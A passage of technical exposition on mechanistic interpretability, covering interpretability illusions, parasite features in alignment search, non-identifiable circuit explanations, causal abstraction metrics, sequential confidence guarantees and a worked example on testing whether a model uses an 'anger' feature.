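
Restricting the search to linear maps is another safeguard. In the 410-million-parameter model, linear maps came close to a perfect fit only towards the end of training, at roughly the same time as the model itself learned the task. But a linear map can miss a concept that the network stores non-linearly. Sutter and colleagues call this trade-off the non-linear representation dilemma, and they know of no principled way to decide how complex a map may be. Probing has long had a similar problem, since a powerful enough probe can compute a concept that the network doesn't.

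### A disconnected direction joined to a dormant one

Even with a linear map, a concept can pass a causal test without being used. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that swapping activations along a single direction can succeed by turning on a pathway that is normally inactive.

They illustrate this with a network that simply copies a number x. It stores x in units 1 and 3, leaves unit 2 at zero, and computes

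output = 2 × unit 2 + unit 3

Unit 1 is disconnected, because it varies with the input but has no effect on the output. Unit 2 is dormant, because it would affect the output but never varies. Only unit 3 carries the number to the output. Suppose an experimenter runs the network on the input 1 and swaps in values from a run on the input 5.

| State | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
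| Base | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Source | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Unit 3 swapped | 1 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Direction halfway between units 1 and 2 swapped | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

In the last row, the two runs differ along the swapped direction only because unit 1 differs. The edit divides this difference equally between units 1 and 2, and the change in unit 2 raises the output to 5. Someone who saw only the outputs could not tell this swap from the swap of unit 3.

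Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 Small on the task about Anna and Ben. Wang and colleagues had already traced how the model does this task. Some components in layers 7 and 8 signal the position of the repeated name, and later components use that signal to copy the other name. The signal travels through the residual stream, a running total to which every layer adds its output. The feedforward part of layer 8 lies between the two groups of components but contributes little.

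Distributed alignment search found a direction for the name's position both in this feedforward layer and in the residual stream. The table shows how much each swap reduced the model's preference for the right name. A reduction of 100 per cent means the preference is gone, and a larger one means the model favours the wrong name on average. For the residual stream, "disconnected" means having no direct effect on the main components that copy the name.

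| What was swapped | Feedforward layer | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | −8% | 123.6% |
| The direction found | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The disconnected part alone | 0% | 13.9% |

In the feedforward layer, most of the effect depends on activations that cannot influence the output in normal use. The layer reduces 3,072 numbers to 768, which leaves at least 2,304 dimensions with no effect on its output. The false match also held on test sentences with new names, objects, places and templates, so the check that revealed the problem with the non-linear maps does not detect this one. Makelov and colleagues also found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the layer's weights with random ones.

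The residual-stream direction has much better support, because there is evidence independent of the swaps for what sets this variable and what responds to it. The components that signal the name's position write to it. Its cosine similarity with the direction to which the name-copying components are most sensitive is 0.78, compared with about 0.03 for random directions.

The same problem affects attempts to locate facts. In GPT-2 XL, swapping one direction in a feedforward layer could make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, but the effect disappeared when the direction's disconnected part was removed. Makelov and colleagues also showed that, in layers 20 to 35, a well-known method of editing facts by changing a layer's weights is nearly equivalent to an edit along one direction. This may explain why Hase and colleagues found that such editing works even in layers where the fact doesn't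 seem to be stored. The edit still changes the model as intended, but its success doesn't show where the fact was stored.

### Is it an illusion?

Makelov and colleagues call the feedforward direction an interpretability illusion. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object to the label in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. The directions that have no effect on the next layer make up its null space. Activations naturally vary along many directions, some of which lie partly in the null space, so a direction the network uses can also have a component there.

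They support this with the copying network. Unit 3 is supposed to be the genuine direction, but it also has a part in the null space. Swapping unit 3 without that part raises the output from 1 to only 1.8, instead of 5, so the unit appears to fail the test Makelov and colleagues proposed.

This calculation is less damaging than it looks. Wu and colleagues leave the remaining part of the direction shorter than the original, which weakens the edit. Restoring it to full length, as a swap along a direction normally requires, gives an output of 5. But the supposedly illusory direction also gives 5 after the same treatment. The network has a single output, which responds to only one direction, and removing the null-space part turns either candidate into that direction. The copying network therefore can't be used to tell whether the test works, though the more general point about null spaces stands.

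Wu and colleagues also doubt the evidence from GPT-2. Swapping the feedforward direction changed the model's answer in at most 4.2 per cent of cases, which they regard as a failure to find any relevant structure. Makelov and colleagues had argued that several components usually share a signal, so a component that consistently removes almost half of the model's preference is important even if it rarely changes the answer. The results Makelov and colleagues report on facts are harder to dismiss this way, because those swaps did change the model's answers.

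There is a deeper disagreement about what counts as a part of the network. Rotating the copying network's three units gives another description of the same network, in which the illusory direction plays the role of unit 3. Similarly, the feedforward layer could contain two directions that both carry the name's position but cancel each other out. Makelov and colleagues accept that they cannot rule this out, but they consider it unlikely because almost every feedforward layer between two communicating components would need such a pair, including layers with random weights.

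*Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) compares the effect of swapping one direction with the effect of swapping the whole state. In the feedforward layer, swapping the direction has a large effect, while swapping the whole state does not have the intended effect. This is suspicious but not decisive, because the size of an effect does not show how it arises. In the residual stream, swapping the well-supported direction also has a larger effect than swapping the whole state, and in the copying network, swapping the illusory direction has exactly the same effect as swapping the whole state.

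### Parasite features

The disconnected direction may still be useful to the network. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a more general kind of false match, which joins two directions that may both have ordinary uses. A discriminative direction separates inputs by some feature, such as whether the subject of a sentence is a man or a woman. A steering direction changes some aspect of the output, such as whether the next verb is singular or plural. A parasite feature reads the first and writes to the second, although the network itself does not connect the two.

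Suppose we add a neuron to a language model that is −1 for masculine subjects and 1 for feminine ones. The neuron has no outgoing connections, so it doesn't affect the model's behavior. But an alignment map can combine the neuron with the direction that controls verb number. If we then copy the combined variable's value from a sentence about a woman into "The man next to the counter", the model continues with "are".

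A linear map makes this easy because it can separate reading from writing. When an experimenter swaps one coordinate, the new state is

new state = base + [r · (source − base)] w

where r is the direction that the edit reads and w is the direction in which it moves the state. With a rotation, r and w are the same. With other invertible linear maps they can differ, provided that r · w = 1. An experimenter can therefore read gender, then move the state along the steering direction by any chosen amount k for each unit of difference in gender.

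The number k has to meet two requirements. Swaps between a man and a woman must move the state far enough to change the verb, and swaps between two women or two men must not. Such a k exists if

gap / spread > (reach + threshold) / separation

Along the discriminative direction, the separation is the smallest difference between states of different genders, and the spread is the largest difference between states of the same gender. Along the steering direction, a state determines the verb once its distance from zero exceeds the threshold. The reach is the largest distance of any natural state from zero, and the gap is the smallest distance between a natural state and the threshold.

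For example, suppose masculine subjects have readings between −1.05 and −0.95 and feminine ones between 0.95 and 1.05, so the separation is 1.9 and the spread is 0.1. Suppose all natural states lie between −3 and −2 on the steering direction, and the verb is singular below −1 and plural above 1. The reach is then 3, the threshold 1 and the gap 1. The left side of the condition is 10 and the right side is about 2.1, so any k between them works. With k = 3, swapping a woman into a sentence about a man moves the state by at least 5.7, which is enough to take it from −3 past 1, while swapping one woman for another moves it by at most 0.3, which is less than the gap.

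Sutter and colleagues prove that a linear map can match the network to the invented rule whenever the condition holds. The proof also needs the network's normal answers to agree with the rule, although the theorem doesn't list this as a condition. Swapping between two identical sentences changes nothing, so the model still outputs "is" after "the woman", where the rule gives "are". In their experiment on this rule, Sutter and colleagues count a swap within one gender as successful if it leaves the model's preference unchanged.

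Rotations can have the same problem, but they can't amplify a small difference. The corresponding theorem for rotations requires half the separation to exceed the reach plus the threshold. In the example, half the separation is 0.95 and the reach plus the threshold is 4, so the condition fails.

Sutter and colleagues used a rotation followed by a linear map of just two coordinates, and swapped one of the two. In Pythia-1b, this was enough to make the subject's gender control whether the verb was singular or plural on held-out sentences, which nobody would expect in a competent model of English. They found the same effect in Qwen2-1.5b and GPT-2 Medium. In Qwen2-1.5b, swaps using this map at the best layer multiplied the odds of the intended verb form by about 17, compared with about 8 for a plain rotation. In GPT-2 Medium, the factor was about 12 for both methods.

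Another invented rule linked the topic of a sentence to its sentiment in Llama 3.1 8B. Swapping "concert" for "breakfast" changed whether the model classified a sentence as positive or negative, even with the same adjectives. Such swaps changed the odds by a factor of about 37 on nouns and adjectives that had not appeared in training. As with the feedforward layer of GPT-2, success on new words did not show that the model used the variable.

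### The carried one

Invented rules are unlikely to mislead anyone, because nobody would propose them. Sutter and colleagues therefore also studied a plausible variable, the carry in addition, from *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods. When people add 38 and 45, they get 13 in the ones column and carry 1 to the tens. If a language model does the same, replacing its carry with the "no carry" from 12 + 31 should lower its answer from 83 to 73.

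Llama 3.1 8B answers 99.1 per cent of two-digit additions correctly, but rotations alone failed to find a variable for the carry. The rotation with an added two-coordinate map found a variable that controlled the answer accurately, especially at layer 20. Taken alone, this result might mean that the model represents the carry in a way that rotations alone can't capture.

Two further results count against that reading. First, the same kind of map could make the carry change the answer by any amount from 1 to 9, with at least 96.6 per cent accuracy. No sensible method of addition adds 7 to the answer because of a carry, so success with 10 is weak evidence that the model carries in this way.

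Second, Sutter and colleagues removed the plane formed by the two coordinates from the model's activations. Accuracy on addition was still 98.8 per cent, compared with an average of 99.12 per cent, with a variation of 0.13 points, when they removed random planes instead. Removing the discovered plane reduced accuracy slightly more than removing a random plane usually did, but far less than one would expect if the model depended on that plane whenever a sum involved a carry.

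Earlier research found that when one component of a language model is removed, other components can take over its function. A small loss of accuracy after removing the plane is therefore strong evidence that the model doesn't need the plane, but weaker evidence that it doesn't normally use it.

### Mapping what happens across the plane

Sutter and colleagues also propose inspecting a suspicious variable by mapping its intervention landscape. They move the model's state to many points across the plane, using a randomly chosen test prompt at each point, and record how the output changes. They then compare this map with the positions of the natural states.

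For a genuine feature, each natural state lies in the region that produces the matching output. Sutter and colleagues found this pattern for subject-verb number agreement, where singular subjects lie in the region for singular verbs and plural subjects lie in the region for plural verbs. Additions with and without a carry form two separate clusters, but both lie in a region where the answer stays the same. The regions where the answer rises or falls by 10 are on either side.

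A simplified version shows how swapping one coordinate can still work. Let c be 1 with a carry and −1 without one, and let s be the steering value, which is 0 for every natural state. Suppose the answer falls by 10 when s is −1. The alignment map uses the coordinates

A = c + s

B = c − s

A and B both equal 1 when an addition has a carry, and both equal −1 when it doesn't.

| Swap from "no carry" into "carry" | A | B | c | s | Answer |
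|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | Unchanged |
| A only | −1 | 1 | 0 | −1 | Falls by 10 |
| A and B | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 | Unchanged |

The complete swap moves the state from one natural cluster to the other and does not change the answer. Only the partial swap changes the answer, because it creates a combination that no addition produces. The divergent representations that Grant and colleagues studied arise in a similar way, but a parasite feature can also put the model in a state that it reaches naturally on other inputs.

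Sutter and colleagues take perpendicular discriminative and steering directions as a sign that a feature is parasitic. The positions of the clusters seem more reliable than the angle, since a linear map can change the angle between two directions. But the positions can also mislead if the model stores the carry in two places and can work from either, because swapping the contents of one place may then leave the answer unchanged even though the model uses that place. The landscape also covers only one plane at one layer, and Sutter and colleagues accept that the model may represent the carry elsewhere, perhaps non-linearly.

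The definition is also somewhat uncertain, because a feature is parasitic only if its two directions are causally independent, and Sutter and colleagues don't define that term formally. It is easy to apply to gender and verb number, which are unrelated in English, but harder to apply to the carry, which determines the tens digit in arithmetic. The verdict on the carry therefore depends on the geometry, the removal test and the success of the absurd variants.

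### Several explanations for one network

A network can match more than one explanation even without parasite features. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) use the statistical term "identifiable" for an explanation that is the only candidate to meet the criteria for judging it. They tested whether explanations were identifiable in networks small enough that they could check every candidate.

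Méloux and colleagues studied a network with two hidden layers of three neurons that computed "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. An algorithm can compute this by checking whether at least one input is true and whether both are, then answering "true" if only the first check succeeds. Another algorithm can check separately for "only the first" and "only the second", and answer "true" if either holds. The researchers tested only two candidate algorithms, and the network matched both perfectly under interchange interventions. Each algorithm could also be located in several places in the network.

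Starting from the network instead of an algorithm also left more than one possible explanation. Researchers often look for a circuit, a part of the network that reproduces its behaviour, and then interpret the circuit's neurons. Méloux and colleagues found many circuits that reproduced the behaviour without error, and a single circuit could have several consistent interpretations.

Several descriptions of one system can be compatible. For example, a walker's movements between communities can be predictable from either its present community or just that community's size. Those two descriptions keep different amounts of detail, but Méloux and colleagues compared explanations of the same behaviour at the same level of detail. If two of these explanations disagree about which intermediate step the network computes, or where, a perfect score for one is not evidence against the other.

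It may still be possible to tell whether two networks work in the same way without specifying how either one works. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, treat two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. To estimate this, they make variants of each network by changing components that don't matter for the task. They then check whether one network's activations are about as similar to the other network's as to those of its own variants. The resulting score, congruity, is near 1 if the two comparisons are indistinguishable.

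Sun and Toneva first tested this on networks whose algorithms they knew. They wrote six programs that check whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once, and made 100 networks from each program. Congruity was high between networks from the same program. It averaged 0.43 between networks from different programs that began by sorting the list, and 0.01 between networks that sorted and networks that counted.

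Sun and Toneva then compared language models on the task about Anna and Ben, for which earlier researchers had found one circuit in GPT-2 models and another in Pythia models. Congruity averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. This suggests that researchers could study a small model and apply the results to a larger one in the same family. But the method requires knowing which components don't matter, and for the language models, they took this information from published circuits. If several circuits fit equally well, choosing a different one could change the score.

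### Effects and mechanisms

Claims about the effects of edits can still be true despite these results. In Pythia-1b, a particular change to the activations does make plural verbs more likely. Someone who only wants to control a model can rely on that effect wherever tests have confirmed it, whether or not the model normally uses the variable. Méloux and colleagues describe a pragmatic position of this kind, in which an explanation only needs to support prediction or control.

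The results undermine the inference from "this edit works" to "this is how the network reaches its answer". A supporter of causal abstraction can reply that every such claim is relative to a class of alignment maps, a location and a range of inputs. This reply is reasonable if an alignment could fail under those assumptions. Rotations did fail to find the carry in Llama, and linear maps fitted the 410-million-parameter Pythia model well only after training, so success with restricted maps gives some information about the network. The theorem guarantees that an unrestricted map will succeed for every algorithm that solves the task, so its success gives no such information.

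Stating the class of maps is not enough, because a search over rotations also found the invented gender rule in GPT-2 Medium. Researchers who move to more flexible maps whenever simple ones fail are much like Sofia, who kept reinterpreting Omar's actions until one interpretation confirmed her model. They may have good reason to, because some concepts really are non-linear. But the more maps they are willing to try, the less they learn about the network from a match, unless the same search fails on rules that the network is known not to follow.

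## Testing whether a coarse causal description is valid

A search over alignment maps can give a perfect score to a rule that a network does not follow. Before relying on a metric, researchers can check which mistakes it can detect by applying it to systems whose correct coarse description they already know. Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues tested more than thirty metrics this way on ten simulated systems in *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (July 2026).

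### Ten systems with known descriptions

Each system pairs a detailed simulation with an accepted coarse model. One simulation follows 128 gas particles, and its coarse model is either the ideal gas law or the Van der Waals equation, which corrects that law for the particles' size and attraction. Another follows individual predators and prey. A third follows the voltages in a small adding circuit, and its coarse model is a set of logic gates. Another system is a transformer that ranks numbers. The Tracr compiler built its weights from a short program, so the researchers know exactly which algorithm it runs. The most elaborate system is the MOS 6502, an early home-computer processor, which the researchers describe at the levels of transistors, gates and instructions.

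Méloux and colleagues then deliberately broke each description. For example, they replaced "exclusive or" with "or" in the adding circuit's coarse model, and they fixed one bit of the processor at zero. On an error scale from 0 to 1, they required a metric to give the correct description at most 0.10 and the broken one at least 0.15.

The metrics fall into four families. Observational metrics compare the two models' outputs on ordinary inputs, and functional metrics compare how the outputs change when the inputs change. Information-theoretic metrics compare the information that can be decoded from the models' internal states, for example with a probe. Causal metrics compare the results of interventions, including those on internal variables.

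### The Causal Abstraction Error

The metric that Méloux and colleagues propose, the Causal Abstraction Error, averages the gap between the two routes of the commuting square over many random trials. In each trial, the researcher carries out a macro-intervention in the coarse model and one version of it in the detailed model, coarse-grains the detailed result and measures the distance between the two:

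error = average of D(coarse prediction, coarse-grained detailed result)

D can be any suitable distance, such as the squared difference. The average resembles the one used for approximate abstraction, but the metric also specifies how to sample the interventions and how to test the variables that the coarse model leaves out.

In top-down sampling, the researcher picks values for one or more macro-variables and draws a microstate from the matching cells. In bottom-up sampling, the researcher picks values for micro-variables and works out the corresponding macro-intervention. A perfect abstraction has zero error either way, but the two methods weight errors differently. In one of the ten systems, a network of genes, a protein can have level 0, 1 or 2, and the coarse variable is "on" only at level 2. Top-down sampling sets the coarse variable to "on" in half of the trials, while bottom-up sampling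 does so in a third if each level is equally likely.

An explanation of a large system usually leaves out many micro-variables because they supposedly make no difference. To test this, the researcher makes random changes to them in some trials. The coarse model doesn't represent these changes, so any effect they have on the coarse-grained result increases the model's error.

### Six planted faults

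Méloux and colleagues also built six small models with faults that ordinary behaviour does not reveal. They ran each metric 100 times on the correct and the faulty description and counted a fault as detected if the scores differed significantly.

| Planted fault | Interchange intervention accuracy | Causal Abstraction Error, left-out variables untouched | Full Causal Abstraction Error |
|---|---|---|---|
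| A left-out resource changes the number of prey | Missed | Missed | Detected |
| A backup route opens only when left-out variables change | Missed | Missed | Detected |
| An intermediate value is wrong, and a later equation compensates | Missed | Detected | Detected |
| The coarse model adds an influence that doesn't exist | Detected | Detected | Detected |
| The coarse model is wrong about a state that never occurs naturally | Detected | Detected | Detected |
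| The coarse model omits a real influence | Missed | Detected | Detected |

Interchange interventions can miss errors in a coarse model when those errors cancel out. Suppose the detailed model computes m = 2x and then z = m + 3, while the coarse model computes m = 3x and then z = ⅔m + 3. Both give z = 2x + 3. An interchange intervention replaces m in each model with the value that same model computes on a source input, so the outputs still agree. But if the researcher sets m to 6 in both models, the detailed one gives 9 and the coarse one gives 7.

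The missed influence in the last row is harder to explain. In the detailed model, x affects m, which affects y, while in the coarse model, x affects m and y separately. Swapping m alone should change y only in the detailed model, so the miss is probably due to how the team implemented the swaps rather than a limit of the method.

No observational, functional or information-theoretic metric detected the faults consistently, which is unsurprising because the team designed the faults to evade most of these metrics. The ten larger systems are a fairer comparison, since many of their broken descriptions also give wrong outputs. Causal abstraction metrics best separated correct from broken descriptions on these systems too, while several information-theoretic metrics gave high errors even to correct descriptions.

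The new metric's success is partly built in, however, because the same team chose the systems and the faults, and because the metric and the benchmark use the same definition of validity. The ten systems also provide little evidence about two of the metric's main features. At most two systems have left-out variables to perturb, so the evidence for the test that perturbs them comes mainly from the planted faults. In some systems, including the gas, the predator-prey model and the processor, the simulator outputs the coarse values directly, so the metric never chooses between versions of an intervention.

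The gas simulation shows that the error can measure degrees of validity. At low density, the error in predicting pressure was 0.023 for the ideal gas law and 0.014 for the Van der Waals equation. As the density rose, the ideal gas law failed first, as physicists would expect, and both failed above a density of about 0.45 in the simulation's units. The Van der Waals equation did slightly worse than the ideal gas law at predicting volume and temperature, but such small differences are less trustworthy because each figure came from only ten samples.

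### How many interventions a test needs

For most systems, about 30 interventions were enough to tell an invalid description from a valid one almost every time. More interventions were necessary for the gas because its measurements are noisy.

Thirty random tests are enough only if a wrong description fails often. If it fails on a fraction p of inputs, the probability that n random tests all miss the fault is (1 − p)ⁿ. Reducing this probability to 5 per cent takes about 3/p tests, which is 30 for a fault on 10 per cent of inputs and 300 for a fault on 1 per cent. Thirty tests would miss the rarer fault 74 per cent of the time.

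Méloux and colleagues confirmed this pattern with the transformers that rank numbers. Their wrong description gave the first number the highest rank whenever it was the lowest, which happens in 1 of every ℓ random lists of ℓ different numbers. For lists of 2 to 15 numbers, the number of interventions they needed grew in proportion to ℓ. The formula does not depend on the size of the network, so a large model is no harder to test in this respect than a small one. But a failure that occurs once in a million inputs would take about three million random tests to find.

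### What a low error leaves open

The Causal Abstraction Error tests a coarse-graining map chosen in advance. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that a sufficiently contrived map could still pass. As partial safeguards, they assign each micro-variable to at most one macro-variable, perturb the variables left out, and set several variables at once. The first safeguard is weaker in a neural network, where an alignment map transforms the activations before they are assigned to concepts. Forbidding overlap among the transformed coordinates doesn't limit the transformation itself.

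Because the error is an average, testing whether an intervention is ambiguous also requires checking the spread between its versions.

### Guarantees for a score

Researchers often watch a score as an experiment runs, stop when it looks good, or test more cases like the failures they have already seen. An ordinary confidence interval does not account for these choices because it assumes a sample size fixed in advance. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, adapts methods from sequential statistics to account for them. The researcher first states which inputs and interventions the score averages over, then reports a confidence sequence, which is a range updated after every test. The probability that this range contains the true average at every point is at least 95 per cent, so stopping early cannot invalidate it.

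The simplest confidence sequence needs more tests than an ordinary interval to reach the same precision. After 738 tests, it extends about 0.11 either side of the estimate, compared with 0.05 for an ordinary interval of the same conservative type. A more efficient method uses imaginary bets. For each candidate value of the true average, a gambler starts with £1 and bets against that value at odds that would be fair if it were correct. If it is correct, the gambler has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching £20, so the researcher can reject any candidate against which the gambler does. In Asiaee's experiments, the betting method reduced the number of tests by a factor of 10 to 30.

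One experiment compared a network that recognises handwritten digits with a version that had half the units removed from one layer. Each test swapped some of the remaining units' activations between two images and checked whether the full and reduced networks still agreed. When each unit had a 10 per cent chance of being swapped, the best reduced network agreed with the original 99.0 per cent of the time, and 64 tests were enough to certify agreement of at least 90 per cent. At a 50 per cent chance, the same two networks agreed only 68.9 per cent of the time. A fidelity score therefore means little unless the researcher also reports the intervention distribution.

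Researchers can also test likely failures more often without biasing the estimated failure rate if they weight each test. Suppose one kind of intervention makes up 1 per cent of the stated distribution and always fails, while all others succeed. A sampler that draws from the stated distribution 70 per cent of the time and otherwise picks this intervention will produce failures in 30.7 per cent of tests. Weighting each failed test by 0.01/0.307 brings the estimated failure rate back to 1 per cent.

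Adaptive sampling didn't reduce the number of tests needed in Asiaee's experiments. Certifying the best reduced network took 131 tests instead of 64. Showing that a poor one agreed less than 70 per cent of the time took a median of 118 tests with the better of two adaptive samplers, compared with 88 with ordinary random sampling. Adaptive sampling may still be useful for collecting failures to study.

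Screening many candidates also produces false discoveries. Someone who tests 1,000 useless components at the 5 per cent level should expect about 50. Asiaee's simplest correction divides the permitted error rate by the number of candidates. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a survey of open problems, calls for methods of this kind for screening thousands of neurons. It adds that researchers have no agreed way to judge whether an interpretation is complete, minimal or general.

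Asiaee stresses that a precise score doesn't establish that an explanation is right. On the task about Anna and Ben, restoring 13 attention heads in GPT-2 Small recovered 97.2 per cent of the model's normal preference for the right name, and restoring three recovered 96.4 per cent. These precise scores don't determine which set of heads is the mechanism.

### Unstated assumptions

Lin and Liu argue that interpretability papers should state the assumptions that connect a measured effect to a causal conclusion. Examples include the assumptions that an activation swap did not open a dormant pathway and that a sparse autoencoder's features are real units of the network.

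Lin and Liu audited ten well-known papers. None had a section on the assumptions behind its causal claims. Six discussed these assumptions partially, and four did not state them. Five papers treated a good score on some metric as support for a causal claim without separately stating what the claim assumed, and another three did so in part.

They then extended the audit to 30 papers and again found no dedicated section. This adds very little, because the coders read only titles, abstracts and basic details, so they couldn't have seen a section in the main text. The coders also often disagreed about what counted as disclosing an assumption. Depending on how the researchers resolved these disagreements, either 19 or 26 papers substituted a metric for an assumption. The firmer evidence therefore comes from ten papers, which the researchers chose deliberately and one person coded.

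Lin and Liu's recommendation doesn't depend on the exact numbers. They ask authors to say whether a claim is causal, name the strategy that supports it, list the assumptions, and explain what would count against each one and how the conclusion would change if it failed. They accept that such statements could become boilerplate, but readers can challenge a stated assumption more easily than an unstated one.

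### Matching claims to evidence

Joshi and colleagues use Judea Pearl's hierarchy of questions to compare the strength of claims with the strength of evidence. Their main example is a language model that refuses harmful requests.

| Level | Claim about refusal | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Observational | These activations predict refusal | Activations and responses for many prompts |
| Interventional | Changing these activations changes how often the model refuses | Edits tested over a stated set of prompts |
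| Counterfactual | On this prompt, where the model complied, a different activation would have made it refuse | A comparison for the same prompt, with everything else specified |

Evidence at one level does not by itself support a claim at a higher one. For instance, a successful edit does not establish that the edited component is necessary, because another component might have the same effect.

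If a model's output involves no random choices, a researcher can test a counterfactual claim about a fully specified edit by running the same prompt with and without the edit and comparing the results. For such edits, Joshi and colleagues seem too pessimistic in considering counterfactual claims largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. Claims about concepts are harder to test. For example, "The model would have refused if it had recognised the request as harmful" has a definite answer only if every version of that recognition leads to refusal on that prompt.

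In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, Joshi and colleagues found that 53.5 per cent could be read as stronger than the method supported. Typical examples were saying that a model "encodes" something after training a probe, or calling a set of components "the circuit" after swapping activations. Language models did most of the annotation, and seven of them agreed only moderately about how strong each claim was. The figure also depends on how literally such phrases are taken, and it fell to 47 per cent when some conventional expressions were read more leniently. Joshi and colleagues present the gap between claim and method as a risk of misreading, not as evidence that the findings are wrong.

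### A worked test

Suppose an alignment search has found ten directions in one layer of a customer-service model that seem to represent whether a customer is angry. A fixed rule classifies the ten coordinates as "calm" or "angry". A researcher wants to claim that anger makes the model apologise. All the figures below are invented.

The researcher first writes down the outcome (the probability that the reply opens with an apology) and a tolerance of 0.10. The claim covers complaints in English. The researcher also decides to use 150 messages, which gives a 95 per cent chance of including at least one with a problem that affects 2 per cent of such messages.

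Next, the researcher sets the concept to each value in five ways. Four use coordinates copied from real messages on different subjects, and the fifth adds a steering vector until the rule gives the intended value. The table shows the average probability of an apology over the same 150 messages.

| Source of the coordinates | Set to calm | Set to angry |
|---|---|---|
| Late deliveries | 0.12 | 0.70 |
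| Bills | 0.10 | 0.74 |
| Faulty goods | 0.14 | 0.68 |
| Returns | 0.11 | 0.72 |
| Steering vector | 0.13 | 0.31 |

The averages for calm and angry differ by 0.51, but the versions of "angry" differ by as much as 0.43, so setting the concept to "angry" is ambiguous. Without the steering vector, the versions of "angry" differ by at most 0.06, and the averages for calm and angry differ by 0.59.

The steering vector is worth treating separately because it may work through the normally inactive pathways that Grant and colleagues describe. Steering can also succeed without recreating a natural state. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) reports one case in which copying the exact final-token activations from a correct prompt had less than 2 per cent of the effect of a reference intervention on all layers. The researcher can therefore limit the claim to coordinates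 that real messages produce. But because the researcher chose this restriction after seeing the results, it needs to be tested again with new messages and new sources.

Averages over messages can also hide disagreement between versions. Coordinates from late deliveries and from returns might both average about 0.7 even though they produce apologies to different customers. The researcher should compare the versions message by message.

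The researcher perturbs the rest by keeping the anger coordinates fixed and replacing the layer's other activations with those from other complaints. The probability of an apology should stay near 0.71 if only anger matters. If it falls to 0.30 when the replacements come from messages that blame the courier, the coarse description needs a second variable for whom the customer blames, or the claim has to exclude such messages.

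These steps test the effect of setting the concept. To test whether the model uses the concept without intervention, the researcher can follow *Does the Model Use the Feature?* (2026), which tests features at values that natural inputs produce. Suppose the model apologises to angry customers with probability 0.75. Changing the coordinates to values that calm messages produce should lower this probability substantially. If it doesn't, the model either doesn't use the feature or can produce the same answer another way.

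The paper also describes a downstream rescue, in which the researcher edits an earlier layer so that the anger coordinates in the later layer take calm values. The probability of an apology falls from 0.75 to 0.20. Restoring only those coordinates to their original values raises it to 0.64. This recovers 0.44 of the 0.55 drop, or 80 per cent, which suggests that most of the edit's effect passes through the anger coordinates.

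Both procedures need controls. The researcher should repeat them on a feature that the model is known to use, to check that the procedures can detect a real effect. The researcher should also run the whole test, including the original search, on an absurd rule, such as that the model apologises to customers whose names begin with a vowel. This second control is needed because a parasite feature might pass the swaps, the removal and the rescue, since they all change the same coordinates. If the absurd rule also passes, the results for anger are evidence only that the researcher can control the apologies.
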